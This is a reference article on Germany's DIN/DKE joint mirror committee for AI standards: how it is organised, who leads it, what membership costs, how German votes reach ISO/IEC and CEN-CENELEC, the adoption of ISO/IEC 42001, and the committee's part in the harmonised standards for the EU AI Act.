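# The DIN/DKE Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence (NA 043-01-42 GA)

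## What the committee is, how it is organised and who leads it

The DIN/DKE Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence (NA 043-01-42 GA) decides Germany's position on proposed AI standards and presents it abroad. DIN, the German Institute for Standardization, and DKE, the German Commission for Electrical, Electronic and Information Technologies, run it together. It mainly follows the work of two other committees, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, which writes AI standards for worldwide use, and CEN-CENELEC JTC 21, which writes them for Europe, including those meant to support the EU's AI Act. DIN's *Jahresbericht 2025*, the annual report of the department that houses the joint committee, gives the committee's remit as standards and practices for the tools, processes and fields of application of AI, with attention to the opportunities and risks for society.

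### DIN, DKE and the idea of a mirror committee

DIN is a private, non-profit association. Its official standing comes from a 1975 contract in which the federal government recognises it as the national standards organisation and as Germany's representative in non-governmental international standards bodies. In return, DIN gives priority to projects in the public interest and undertakes to keep its procedures fair enough for less powerful parties to take part. Gabler (2019) summarised the contract for DIN's government relations office in *KI-Normung und -Standardisierung auf nationaler, europäischer und internationaler Ebene*.

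DKE is formally a DIN standards committee, but an external one, because VDE, the German association for electrical engineering, is responsible for it and employs its staff. DIN and DKE divide their work in the same way as the international and European standards organisations. DIN represents Germany in ISO, the general international standards organisation, and in CEN, its European counterpart. DKE represents Germany in IEC and CENELEC, which cover electrical engineering.

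All four of those organisations work through national members, so a German company or university takes part through a mirror committee rather than in its own right. Sehnert (2018) described in *Artificial Intelligence at DIN e.V* how such a committee comes about. When DIN decides to take an active part in an international or European project, it assigns the subject to a working committee, which then gathers German views and presents them abroad in written comments or through delegates.

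The joint committee belongs to NIA, DIN's Standards Committee on Information Technology and IT Applications. NIA is large (DIN counts more than 900 experts, chairs and funders in it) and mirrors a long list of bodies, on everything from programming languages to postal services. A steering committee of about 35 people decides its strategy and distributes its money, and DKE has representatives there too. The committee number is easy to read once NIA is in view. NA 043 is NIA itself and 01 is its division for basic IT standards. The 42 matches SC 42, just as NIA's committee on programming languages has the number 22 and follows SC 22. GA marks a shared committee; an ordinary DIN committee has AA instead. (DIN still prints AA in some headings of the 2025 report, so both versions of the number are in circulation. They mean the same committee.)

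These committees produce standards and specifications. For a standard (*Norm*), the drafters must reach consensus through a public objection procedure, in which DIN publishes the draft and anyone may object within a fixed period, usually four months. Specifications, which include the DIN SPEC documents, can rest on much narrower agreement, and DIN acknowledges that the degree of consensus behind them varies considerably. According to Sehnert, a standard takes two to three years and a specification three to twelve months.

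### Founding, growth and the change to a joint committee

DIN founded the committee in January 2018, three months before SC 42 first met in Beijing. By June it had 27 experts, most of them new to standards work, and Sehnert described them as working from scratch. A year later Gabler counted 36 active experts and noted that a national working committee normally has fewer than 21. *KI-Standardisierung auf nationaler und internationaler Ebene* (Höhndorf, 2023) reports more than 100 experts for November 2022, and DIN's *NIA Jahresbericht 2023* reports 111.

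Those numbers are unusually high for NIA, but its multimedia committee had 132 members in the same year. NIA was also winding up committees with two, three and six members because it could not find anyone to chair them.

SC 42 also grew, from 19 participating countries in 2018 (Sehnert) to 36 in 2023 (Höhndorf). That growth gives the German committee more drafts to read and more ballots to answer, so its size probably reflects workload as well as interest in AI.

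The committee belonged to DIN alone for about its first three years. Höhndorf dated its change to a joint DIN/DKE committee to 2021. DIN's 2023 report gives the month as November but omits the year, so the change probably happened in November 2021.

DIN and DKE probably share the committee because AI standardisation involves both organisations. SC 42 sits under JTC 1, the information technology committee that ISO and IEC run together, and JTC 21 belongs jointly to CEN and CENELEC. DIN represents Germany in ISO and CEN, while DKE does so in IEC and CENELEC. This explanation is an inference from the structure, and it has limits. The DIN-only committee had been able to follow SC 42 since 2018, and the SC 42 membership lists that Sehnert and Höhndorf reproduced show DIN as the German member both before and after the change, so Germany did not gain a new seat there. The change plausibly brought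 the electrical engineering side into the discussion before Germany takes a position. DIN reports closer cooperation with DKE in shared committees since 2021, and NIA now has other shared committees on cybersecurity and on the digital product passport.

How much DKE helps run the committee day to day is less clear. Every manager DIN lists for the joint committee and its groups works in DIN's NIA office, but for a shared committee on ergonomics, the same report lists a manager from each of the two partners.

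### The 2024 reform and the working groups

With more than a hundred members, the committee had become too large to discuss individual drafts easily. In 2024 DIN created four working groups (*Arbeitskreise*, AK) under it, for foundational standards and conformity, data, trustworthiness, and applications. DIN attributes the change to the large number of projects and the experts' differing interests. Someone interested in data quality, for example, no longer has to attend discussions of terminology.

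The reform moved nearly all the technical work to the groups, which now follow and discuss every project. The full committee still prepares the European and international plenary meetings and discusses general standards policy. In 2025 it met eight times, once in Berlin and otherwise online, while the four groups met 35 times in total: eleven times for foundational standards, eight for data, nine for trustworthiness and seven for applications. DIN gives no membership figures for the new groups in that report, so it is not clear how the 111 members of 2023 divided among them.

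DIN's web page *KI-Qualität und Prüfverfahren* now lists an older group, on AI quality and testing, as dormant. NIA uses this status for committees that have no projects for the time being, and it can revive them. The page gives no date or reason for the change. DIN founded the group on 16 March 2022 and counted it among the bodies set up to carry out the first edition of the German Standardization Roadmap on AI. Daniel Loevenich led it. In 2023 it had 23 members, met three times, and was drafting DIN/TS 92004, a scheme for sorting the risks of an AI system over its whole life cycle.

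The four groups closely follow the layout of SC 42, as the table shows. The table combines the list in DIN's 2025 report with two later additions. According to DIN's *ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42/JWG 7*, the applications group also tracks the work of a joint group with ISO's committee for financial services, and DIN's *ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42/AHG 8 Best practices for new proposals* assigns that small group to the full committee. In the table, WG stands for a working group of SC 42, JWG for one shared with another committee, and AG, AHG and JAG for advisory and ad hoc groups.

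| German group | SC 42 groups it follows |
|---|---|
| Full joint committee | AG 3 (roadmapping), AHG 7 (joint development review), AHG 8 (new proposals) |
| Foundational standards and conformity | WG 1 (foundational standards), JWG 6 (conformity assessment) |
| Data | WG 2 (data) |
| Trustworthiness | WG 3 (trustworthiness), JWG 2 (testing of AI systems) |
| Applications | WG 4 (use cases and applications), WG 5 (computational approaches), AHG 4 (liaison with the IT security committee), JAG (AI and sustainability), JWG 7 (financial services) |
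| DIN committee on AI in medicine | JWG 3 (health informatics) |
| DKE group on functional safety | JWG 4 (functional safety and AI) |
| DIN group on natural language processing | JWG 5 (language processing) |

The applications group has by far the most varied work. One of its newer projects, a technical report on what standards the financial industry needs for AI, began in October 2025, according to DIN's *Standardization needs for the application of artificial intelligence in the financial services*.

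The working groups in the last three rows fall outside the joint committee. DIN writes that the joint committee mirrors all the working groups of SC 42, but the table in the same report assigns three of the shared groups to other German bodies. Medicine goes to a separate DIN committee, functional safety (keeping a machine from doing harm when something in it fails) to a DKE group, and language processing to a third body. This makes sense because SC 42 shares the work in each case with a committee that has its own experts, but a hospital supplier with views on AI in diagnosis may need a different committee. At least one field is covered by two German bodies, as NIA's software engineering committee also lists the group on testing AI systems among those it follows, alongside the trustworthiness group.

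No such table exists for JTC 21. Its five working groups divide the subject differently, into strategy, operational aspects, engineering aspects, foundational and societal aspects, and cybersecurity, so DIN assigns European projects to German groups one at a time. DIN says this is because the national structure follows that of ISO and IEC. Following the international structure fits NIA's general policy, which puts international work first and supports European projects where someone can show a specifically European need. For example, DIN's *EN ISO/IEC 22989* (2023), the European edition of SC 42's standard on AI concepts and terminology, sits with the foundational standards group.

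In June 2025 NIA founded a separate committee with a confusingly similar name, the Committee on Resource-Efficient Software and Artificial Intelligence (NA 043-01-08 AA). It deals with definitions, metrics and methods for measuring the resources that software and AI systems consume over their life cycle, and it is preparing a resource-accounting standard for software, AI applications and digital services. The committee grew out of a national consultation connected with ISO, and funding from the economics ministry helped NIA to start it. In 2025 it did not mirror any committee abroad, but its members hope to take their ideas to the international level later. The joint committee's applications group still handles sustainability work from SC 42, so the two committees will presumably have to coordinate.

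### Chairs, deputies and staff

Tarek Besold chaired the joint committee in May 2023, when Höhndorf listed him as the contact, and DIN's report for that year also lists him as chair. His deputies were Peter Deussen, Lukas Höhndorf, Martin Meyer and Wei Wei. In the report for 2025, Deussen is chair and the other three are still deputies. The 2024 reform also took place between the two reports, but neither report gives a date for the change of chair or connects it to the reform.

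Two of the deputies also head working groups. Wei leads the group on foundational standards and conformity, and Höhndorf leads the group on trustworthiness. Martin Saerbeck heads the data group, and Stefan Arntzen and Annegrit Seyerlein-Klug jointly head the applications group.

Members bring the interests of whoever sends them, but the record of these leaders' employers is thin. In 2023, DIN listed Deussen's employer as Microsoft Deutschland in its entry for NIA's cloud computing committee, which he also chaired and still chaired in 2025. Höhndorf described himself in May 2023 as programme manager for AI conformity assessment at IABG, a German engineering and testing company. Both affiliations may have changed since. Neither annual report gives an employer for Besold, Meyer or Wei in its entry on the committee, and the 2025 report gives none for the heads of the working groups. The sources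 also don't name the chair before Besold. Gabler's account of the committee in 2019 covers its size and composition but not its leadership, and the annual report for 2023 goes back no further than Besold.

The chair and deputies come from the committee's experts, and DIN employees manage the committee. Katharina Sehnert was the contact in 2018 and was still listed in the report for 2023. By the 2025 report, Amelie Buss was responsible for the full committee, Pauline Böhm for the foundational standards group and Eva Zeitz for the other three groups.

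That arrangement seems to have changed again. An undated speaker biography, AIDAQ's *Anna Petschulies*, describes Petschulies as project coordinator at the "DIN AI Office" and lists managing the joint committee among her duties. DIN's web pages now give her as the contact for the terminology standard in Böhm's group, and Sobhi Mahmoud as the contact for the financial services project in one of Zeitz's groups. Both were on NIA's staff list in December 2025 without a committee, so the change probably came in 2026. There is no comparable sign of a new chair or deputies in 2026, and the 2025 report remains the latest list of who holds those posts.

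## Who takes part and how a German position reaches ISO and IEC

In principle, anyone can join the joint committee, but members need authorisation from the organisation that sends them, so people without an organisation probably cannot join. Interested experts start by writing to the DIN employee who manages the committee, and they can attend one or at most two meetings as guests. To join, they must also accept DIN's rules for standards work, which include giving DIN the right to use any text they contribute. Members get access to docs.DIN, the server that holds the committee's documents.

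The committee decides whom to admit and must keep all interested groups in balance, though DIN sets no quotas for this. It is far above the normal maximum of 21 members, with 111 in 2023, and DIN gives no reason for the exception. Its four working groups may also have exceeded 21, since they would have averaged about 28 members if each committee member had joined just one.

### Fees and time

A seat costs €1,350 plus 7% VAT for 2026, and seats in the full committee and each working group are charged separately. A firm with seats in the full committee and two working groups therefore pays €4,050 before VAT, or €4,333.50 with it. Seats in all five bodies would cost €6,750 before VAT.

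Representatives of public bodies, university professors and staff of public research institutes pay nothing. DIN attributes this exemption to its agreements with the federal government. Its fee rules in the 2025 report list no discount for small firms, consumer organisations or NGOs, so under them a start-up with five employees pays as much per seat as a multinational. DIN may have separate arrangements for some of these groups.

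For most companies, staff time in meetings probably costs more than the seats. A firm that followed the full committee and the work on foundational standards and trustworthiness in 2025 had 28 of the year's 43 meetings to attend. If each meeting takes half a day, which is a guess, that comes to 14 working days, not counting time spent reading drafts.

### From a draft to a German vote

An international standard goes through six stages, which Sehnert set out in her 2018 slides. National members first approve a proposal for a new project. Experts prepare a text, the committee works through one or more drafts, and a more mature draft goes out for enquiry. The members then approve a final draft, and ISO and IEC publish it.

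In Germany, the responsible working group discusses each draft and tries to agree on comments and a vote. Sehnert described the result as a national position, which the mirror committee develops by consensus as far as possible. Her slides don't cover what happens when consensus fails. DIN's 2025 report refers to a general guideline and NIA's rules of procedure for how committees work.

Each country has one vote in ISO, so Germany had one of the 36 votes in SC 42 in 2023. A mirror committee with more than a hundred members gets no extra votes, but it has more people to read drafts, write comments and join the drafting groups before the ballot.

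The single vote also hides disagreement inside Germany. If the software companies in a working group want to approve a draft and the consumer representatives want to reject it, SC 42 still receives one German answer, and the losing side cannot vote separately. This makes it very important who sits on the German committee.

### Delegates and experts

Germans take part in SC 42 in two capacities, one of them as delegates to its plenary meetings. SC 42 takes its decisions as a committee at these meetings, and the delegates must present the position agreed in Germany. The responsible German committee names the delegation and its head, and the delegation reports back afterwards. The committee could send different people each time, but Sehnert advised some continuity, with changes when the agenda includes particular topics. One level up, at JTC 1, NIA's steering committee chooses the German delegation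 and sets its negotiating limits.

Experts join the SC 42 working groups that write the standards and stay until the work is finished or the committee withdraws them. They take part as individuals, not as official representatives of Germany, which gives them much more room than delegates to negotiate on technical questions. For example, if the German committee objects to a definition, a delegate has to oppose it at the plenary, but an expert in the drafting group can accept a compromise that nobody in Germany had considered.

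Experts are formally independent, but Sehnert wrote that they must be able to identify with the national position and agree with the planned approach, and that the mirror committee should involve them in preparing it. Experts have good reason to keep the committee informed, because if the two sides work together badly, DIN may later vote against a draft that its own expert helped to write.

DIN requires active participation in the German mirror committee before it sends anyone to the corresponding international or European body, so a company can't join SC 42 by paying for a seat and skipping the German meetings. International and European partner organisations can also appoint people to these bodies. These appointees mainly represent the organisation that appointed them, and Sehnert recommended that the mirror committee invite them as guests and tell them the German view.

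### German roles in SC 42

In 2018 Germany supplied the editor for SC 42's project on AI concepts and terminology, the person responsible for turning the group's decisions into a text. That project became ISO/IEC 22989, published in 2022. DIN lists the European edition of June 2023 as current. The editor's job presumably ended with publication, and the available records don't show whether a German is editing any revision.

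Other countries held the senior positions when SC 42 began. The United States ran the secretariat, while Canada led the group on foundational standards, Ireland the one on trustworthiness, Japan the one on applications and China the one on computational approaches. DIN's list of the 19 international and European secretariats that NIA ran in 2025 includes none in SC 42 or JTC 21. The list covers only secretariats, so Germans may still edit individual projects there.

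DIN's 2025 report names no convenor for the group that connects SC 42 with SC 27, the international committee for IT security, so a German lead is possible but unconfirmed. Germany has a much firmer position in SC 27 itself, where NIA has run the secretariat since 1990 and made keeping it one of its goals for 2026.

### The charge that large companies dominate

Critics of AI standardisation often argue that large companies have too much influence because they can afford to send people to many meetings. The most detailed public dispute about this concerns the European committee, JTC 21. On 16 July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. The group described AI standard-setting as "dominated by a few large companies". It wanted the European Commission to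 publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants disclose their clients, make minutes and working documents public, and improve the balance of interests.

The Ombudsman (Anjinho, 2025) opened an inquiry on 26 September with a list of questions and a request to inspect documents. In its reply, the European Commission cited a questionnaire that JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness launched in March 2025. The Commission said the results show that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents make up more than half of the experts.

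That is evidence against the charge, but it is not very strong. The reply gives one combined figure for four groups, with no response rate, and the full results are on an internal CEN-CENELEC platform. "Independents" could include consultants who work for large companies, which is what the campaign group wanted to find out. The Commission has no official statistics of its own, and the platform's member list shows only which national body appointed each expert. Even an accurate headcount would not show who does most of the drafting.

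The Commission also defended industry's presence, arguing that companies have a central role because they have the technical knowledge and will be the main users of the standards. It rejected applying the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups because they would exclude companies that provide AI systems. This is a reasonable argument against excluding companies, but it doesn't explain why their experts' employers should stay confidential. To justify the confidentiality, the Commission cited the CEN-CENELEC code of conduct, under which participants are not to reveal each other's identity or affiliation without consent when they use information from outside the official minutes.

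CEN and CENELEC replied in a separate annex that they had done more than usual to inform the public about AI standards, through a website, a LinkedIn group and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers. They added that anyone can comment on a finished draft through the national members. But the newsletter, *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) coordinates, warns that all ongoing projects are confidential and sends readers with detailed questions to their national standards body, which in Germany is DIN.

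Part of the dispute is about when a standard becomes law. In March 2024 the EU Court of Justice ruled that there is an overriding public interest in access to harmonised standards that form part of EU law. The Commission argued that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the EU's Official Journal cites it, and that the ruling therefore doesn't cover drafts, agendas or minutes. It added that releasing preparatory material would harm CEN and CENELEC commercially. The European Ombudsman, Anjinho, replied in a letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that the court had taken no position on minutes or lists of participants, and she asked for a meeting on the subject.

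Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) reports no maladministration. She found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and was working to increase civil society participation. She still encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparency and made several suggestions. Her office announced the result two days later under the headline *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

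None of this measures the German committee. DIN was not a party to the case, and its general answer to such criticism is the balance rule. NIA's annual report states that industry and trade, public administration, research and consumer representatives make up its committees in balanced proportions, but its entry on the joint committee gives no breakdown by sector to check this against. Gabler's account of the committee's composition dates from 2019 and is too old to show whether the committee is balanced now. EU law requires CEN to report every year on stakeholder participation, but CEN gathers much of the data by surveying DIN and the other national bodies, so it is largely self-reported.

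Consumers have a documented but fairly distant role in NIA. DIN's Consumer Council helps to choose the members of the steering committee, together with the IT industry, trade associations, public administration and researchers, but that committee does not discuss individual AI drafts. Whether the Consumer Council also has a seat on the joint committee is not public. Trade unions and KAN, the German commission for occupational safety and standardisation, do not appear in DIN's description of NIA's membership, but either may still have sent someone, since the rules allow it.

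Such groups are easier to see at the European level. The Commission's reply lists four organisations with representatives in JTC 21, for small firms, consumers, environmental groups and trade unions. The small-firm organisation leads the working group on operational aspects, and the trade unions lead the inclusiveness task group. EU grants help pay for this work. They average €1.37 million a year for the consumer organisation and €366,000 for the trade unions, across all their standards work. These organisations still regard fragmented participation at national level as a handicap. This is consistent with the German fee rules, which exempt professors and officials but apparently not consumer groups or small companies.

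This evidence makes the charge plausible for the German committee but doesn't prove it. A flat fee and a meeting every two weeks suit a company with a standards department better than a small firm, but free seats make it easier for universities and public authorities to take part. The chair's link to Microsoft in 2023 doesn't show who makes up the membership. A published list of members' affiliations would do much to answer the question.

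### ISO/IEC 42001 as an example

The German committee works on adopting standards that SC 42 has finished, such as ISO/IEC 42001. This standard sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and checks an organisation uses to control its AI work. According to DIN's *Information technology*, the page for the German adoption project, it applies to organisations of any size that provide or use products or services that include AI.

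The draft that DIN (2025) issued requires an organisation to adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities. The organisation must assess and treat the risks of its AI, and separately assess how its systems could affect people and society. It then audits itself, has its management review the results and corrects what went wrong. An annex adds specific controls, with guidance on matters such as data quality, incident reporting and suppliers. A hospital that buys diagnostic software would have to consider the effects on patients and decide who is responsible for what, but the standard wouldn't set an acceptable error rate.

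ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in 2023. DIN began its adoption project on 10 February 2025 and issued the draft, in German and English, on 19 September. At that point the document was called DIN ISO/IEC 42001, the form of name used for a German standard taken directly from an international one.

DIN's *Informationstechnik* dates the start of a European project to 4 September 2025, two weeks before the German draft came out. DIN's *prEN ISO/IEC 42001* (2025) records a European draft in November, with public comments open until 12 February 2026. Standards.ie's *EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026* (2026) dates the finished European edition to 18 March. CEN's members have to adopt European standards nationally, which probably explains why the German project changed course. DIN (2026) dates the final German edition, DIN EN ISO/IEC 42001, to August and sells it from €161.20.

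The international standard therefore took more than two and a half years to become a German one. The foundational standards group was responsible for both the German and the European project, and both carried over the international text of 2023. German members could still comment on the translation and on whether Europe should adopt the standard. But anyone who wanted different requirements needed to get them accepted in SC 42 before 2023, through the German vote or an expert in the drafting group.

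European adoption did not give ISO/IEC 42001 a role under the AI Act's rules on quality management. The Commission had assessed the standard for that purpose and found it unsuitable, because the standard and the Act use different concepts of risk and their management systems have different aims. A separate standard, EN 18286, covers those rules, and DIN (2026) dates the German edition of EN 18286 to September.

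Companies can still seek certification to ISO/IEC 42001, usually to show customers that they manage AI responsibly. A certification body audits the company, and an accreditation body checks that the certifier is competent. DQS (2026), a certifier based in Frankfurt, announced on 26 February that the American accreditation board ANAB had accredited it for the standard. The announcement does not show whether DAkkS, Germany's own accreditation body, also accredits certifiers for it. *TÜV-Organisationen bringen KI-Zertifizierung in den Regelbetrieb*, published in the trade magazine *manage it* on 27 November 2026, reported that Germany's TÜV testing organisations were moving AI certification into regular operation, although that could include tests of AI products as well as management systems.

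ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for bodies that audit and certify AI management systems, is now going through the same process. DIN (2026) issued a German-English draft on 24 July and again named the foundational standards group as responsible.

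## The committee's part in the European standards for the AI Act

The AI Act sets general requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, and JTC 21 writes the standards that fill in the technical detail. The standards are voluntary, but companies that follow them gain a legal advantage that an international standard such as ISO/IEC 42001 can't provide. The joint committee decides how Germany comments and votes on the drafts.

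### From the Commission's request to the Official Journal

A harmonised standard begins with a formal request from the European Commission. CEN and CENELEC received the first request on AI in May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law, and an amended one in June 2025. The Commission asked for standards on ten subjects: risk management, datasets, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. The joint committee has little to do at this stage. National governments vote on the Commission's draft request, and CEN and CENELEC, whose members include DIN and DKE, decide whether to accept it.

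JTC 21's working groups then write the drafts. German experts join them through DIN or DKE, and the joint committee's own working groups discuss the texts in Germany. According to the European Commission's reply to the Ombudsman, seven of its officials follow JTC 21 as observers, five of them from the AI Office unit that supervises how the Act is carried out. They don't vote or draft, but they explain the law and warn about text that the Commission would later reject. In February 2025, about a dozen Commission officials reviewed all the drafts. A technically sound German proposal can therefore fail because it doesn't fit the Act.

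When a draft is ready, it goes to every national member for public enquiry. One such enquiry, on a standard for the competences of AI ethicists, ran for twelve weeks, according to the dates in ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). DIN publishes the draft in Germany, and anyone can comment. The responsible working group then decides which comments to submit to JTC 21 as German comments and how Germany should vote.

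JTC 21 normally revises the draft in response to the comments, and the national members then vote on the final text in a second ballot, called the Formal Vote. By then the German committee can accept or reject the text but has little chance to rewrite it.

After CEN and CENELEC publish the standard, the Commission assesses whether it meets the request and reflects the Act. If it does, the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. The joint committee has no vote in this decision. The federal government, like that of any member state, can formally object to a cited standard, and the Commission must then decide whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

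Citation of a standard creates a presumption of conformity. If a company that sells recruitment software follows a cited standard, authorities must presume that the company meets the legal requirements the standard covers, unless they can prove otherwise. An annex to the standard shows which clause corresponds to which requirement. The European Commission's amended request limits the presumption to those requirements, so a company that follows a standard on logging still has to show that its training data are good enough.

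### Germany's vote and the duty to adopt the result

CEN and CENELEC take population into account when counting votes, unlike ISO, where Germany's vote counts the same as Malta's. Under their internal regulations, a draft passes if at least 55% of the members voting approve it and the countries of those approving have at least 65% of the population of all the countries voting. Abstentions don't count. Germany has roughly an eighth of the population of the member countries, so it can't block a draft alone. It would need several allies, including other large countries, to get past 35% of the population.

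Since July 2023, EU law has also allowed only representatives of national standards bodies to decide whether to accept a request for a standard, start the project, or adopt, revise or withdraw the standard. The rule changed less in CEN and CENELEC, which already worked through national members, than in the telecommunications body ETSI, where companies can be members. A multinational or a consumer organisation can therefore help to draft a requested AI standard in JTC 21, but has to persuade national committees, such as the German one, to vote for it.

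DIN must adopt a European standard even if Germany voted against it. CEN and CENELEC members have to give every European standard the status of a national standard, withdraw any conflicting national standard, and stop national work on the subject while the European project is under way. If the joint committee loses a vote on risk management in JTC 21, it therefore can't write a German alternative.

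German votes on the draft standards for the AI Act are not public. The 2025 report from DIN describes how the committee works but does not report votes, and ongoing projects are confidential. The public can see which German group is responsible for a draft, but not whether that group supported it.

### Matching European projects to German groups

DIN has to assign European projects one at a time because the German groups are modelled on SC 42, and the work of a single JTC 21 group can fall to several of them. In November 2025, the work of JTC 21's engineering group included datasets, bias, computer vision, language processing, logging and the robustness of neural networks. If DIN follows the SC 42 pattern, the German data group would handle datasets, the trustworthiness group would handle robustness, and the foundational standards group would handle logging, as SC 42's own foundational group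 does. Language processing would go to the separate DIN group outside the joint committee. These assignments are inferred from the structure of the groups, and DIN may have assigned individual projects differently.

DIN's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act* lists the full committee, rather than any of its working groups, as responsible for a technical report that began on 17 October 2025. The report will explain how the harmonised standards relate to each other and to the Act. It will contain no requirements and give no presumption of conformity, but a company preparing for the Act may well read it first. JTC 21's strategic advisory group is writing the report, so it fits naturally with the full committee, which handles general standards policy.

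Some projects, such as the logging standard ISO/IEC 24970, belong to both SC 42 and JTC 21. ISO leads the drafting, and the text can become a European standard through an agreement between ISO and CEN. For these projects the German group has to consider both international and European users, because a text that suits the rest of the world may not satisfy the AI Act.

### Missed deadlines and the October 2025 shortcut

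The Commission originally wanted the standards by April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025, according to the European Parliament's research briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated 21 October 2026).

DIN attributes the slow progress on the AI standards to continuing, major difficulty in reaching consensus, but it doesn't identify the disputes or Germany's side in them. NIA was also working on three other Commission requests in 2025, and these went better. The standards for the digital product passport made good progress despite controversial discussions, and the first drafts on product cybersecurity and on data came out.

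On 30 September 2025, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC responded by pausing the registration of new AI projects unrelated to the Commission's request until the public enquiries on the requested standards were over. In mid-October, CEN and CENELEC adopted the more controversial measures, under which JTC 21 would set up a small drafting group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts, and a standard could be published after a positive enquiry, without a Formal Vote.

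The second of these considerably reduces national committees' influence over the published text. For example, the German trustworthiness group might find that a draft on logging would force companies to store too much data. Normally it sends a comment during the enquiry, JTC 21 deals with it, and the group checks the new text before the Formal Vote. Under the shortcut, if enough other countries approve the draft, it goes to publication before JTC 21 deals with the comment. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* confirms that JTC 21 will deal with such comments in the next version. Voting "yes, with comments" at the enquiry therefore has almost the same effect as a plain yes, so a group with serious objections has a strong reason to vote no.

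CEN-CENELEC defended the package as exceptional and temporary. The working groups still see each of the six drafts for final comments, the public enquiry remains open to everyone, and work on the next version starts immediately after publication. These points reasonably address openness, but they don't fully address the loss of the second vote. If the Commission cites the first version, companies will build their compliance systems around it, and a correction two years later will be expensive.

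Some experts in JTC 21 objected too. ETUC reported that the chair drew up an implementation plan to take account of their concerns, but ETUC did not describe the concerns or the plan.

The German position on the shortcut is unclear. DIN has a seat on CEN's technical board and DKE on CENELEC's, so both had a chance to influence the decision. DIN's review of 2025 mentions the missed deadline but not the shortcut. German industry could reasonably have supported or opposed the shortcut, because companies wanted the standards quickly but also wanted a chance to correct them.

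The aim was to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. By 21 October, only one had been cited in the Official Journal and the rest were still in development, so CEN and CENELEC looked unlikely to meet the target for most of them.

The Commission has proposed changes to the whole European standardisation system. EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) reported on 7 October that the proposals are meant to speed up standardisation and give smaller companies more representation.

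### EN 18286 and why ISO/IEC 42001 is different

EN 18286 is a standard on quality management systems for providers of high-risk AI. It supports Article 17 of the Act, which requires these providers to have such a system. JTC 21's group on operational aspects agreed the draft unanimously on 14 October 2025, and the public enquiry ran until 22 January 2026.

Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, dates the adoption of EN 18286 to 12 July 2026, almost six months after the enquiry closed. It is not clear whether CEN and CENELEC held a Formal Vote in that time or skipped it, so German comments from the enquiry may have led to changes in the published text or may have been deferred to the next edition.

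Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274 cited EN 18286 in the Official Journal in October. According to Digital Policy Alert, the decision applied from 14 October. *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026), on the Spanish engineering site Ingenieros.es, reported that the Commission announced the citation on 19 October. In July, CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) had already called EN 18286 the first harmonised standard for the Act, but the presumption of conformity began only with the citation.

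A company that follows EN 18286 can rely on the presumption of conformity for the parts of Article 17 that the standard covers. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not give a company this presumption. The certificate may be useful evidence if an authority asks how the company complies with Article 17, but the company still has to show that it does.

The European Commission had already found ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for this purpose and asked for a new standard. The European edition of March 2026 didn't change that, because a European standard gives a presumption of conformity only if the Commission has requested it and cites it.

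EN 18286 covers how a provider organises its work, including documentation and control over an AI system's life cycle. A provider could follow all of it and still sell a hiring tool that discriminates against older applicants. Such discrimination is mainly a matter for the standards on data, bias and risk.

### The other drafts

Those standards are still unfinished. The table combines ETUC's account from November 2025 with a July 2026 list from *AI Act and Standardization* (2026) by Portail Qualité, Luxembourg's public portal for quality and standards. The July list shows which projects are under development but not what stage each has reached.

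| Draft | Subject | Position in November 2025 | Position in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Experts were working through objections to the clause on the risk management process | Under development |
| prEN 18229 | Trustworthiness | Two parts, with new scopes | Three parts under development: logging, transparency, human oversight |
| prEN 18281 | Evaluating computer vision | Committee draft due that month | Under development |
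| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | With JTC 21's leadership and the Commission for preview before the enquiry | Under development |
| prEN 18283 | Managing bias | Working draft due in December | Under development |
| prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of datasets | Working draft due in December | Under development |
| prEN 18285 | Conformity assessment | No details | Under development |
| ISO/IEC 24970 | Logging | Three-month international ballot about to open | Under development |

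The draft standard on cybersecurity seems to be among the more advanced. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* (2026) includes a Slovenian issue of the draft dated 1 July 2026, which suggests the text had reached public enquiry. If so, the German committee would have had to agree on its comments and vote at about the same time.

Risk management is probably the most important gap, since the other requirements depend on what a provider counts as a risk. By November 2025, the experts had settled the objections to the definitions and to the requirements for the risk management system, but not the objections to the risk management process itself.

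In 2025, the first part of the trustworthiness drafts covered logging, transparency and human oversight, and the second covered accuracy and robustness. By July 2026, logging, transparency and human oversight each had a separate part, and accuracy and robustness no longer appeared under the same number. The Luxembourg list covers only major projects, so that work may have moved elsewhere. A split like this can give the German committee new documents to assign and more ballots to answer.

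There is no equivalent work on general-purpose models, the kind used in chatbots. The European Parliament notes that the Commission had not requested standards for them by October 2026 and points companies to a code of practice, which doesn't give a presumption of conformity.

### Germans in JTC 21

Sebastian Hallensleben of VDE, the association responsible for DKE, chaired JTC 21 in 2023. It is not clear whether he still does.

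Christian Grafenauer has the clearest German role in an AI Act standard. StandICT.eu, an EU programme that funds standards experts, lists him in its entry *Artificial intelligence* as a convenor for EN 18286 and gives his country as Germany. The European small-firm organisation leads the group that wrote the standard, so he may hold the post through that organisation rather than DIN, and his role doesn't make EN 18286 a German project. It is also unclear which other projects Germans lead.

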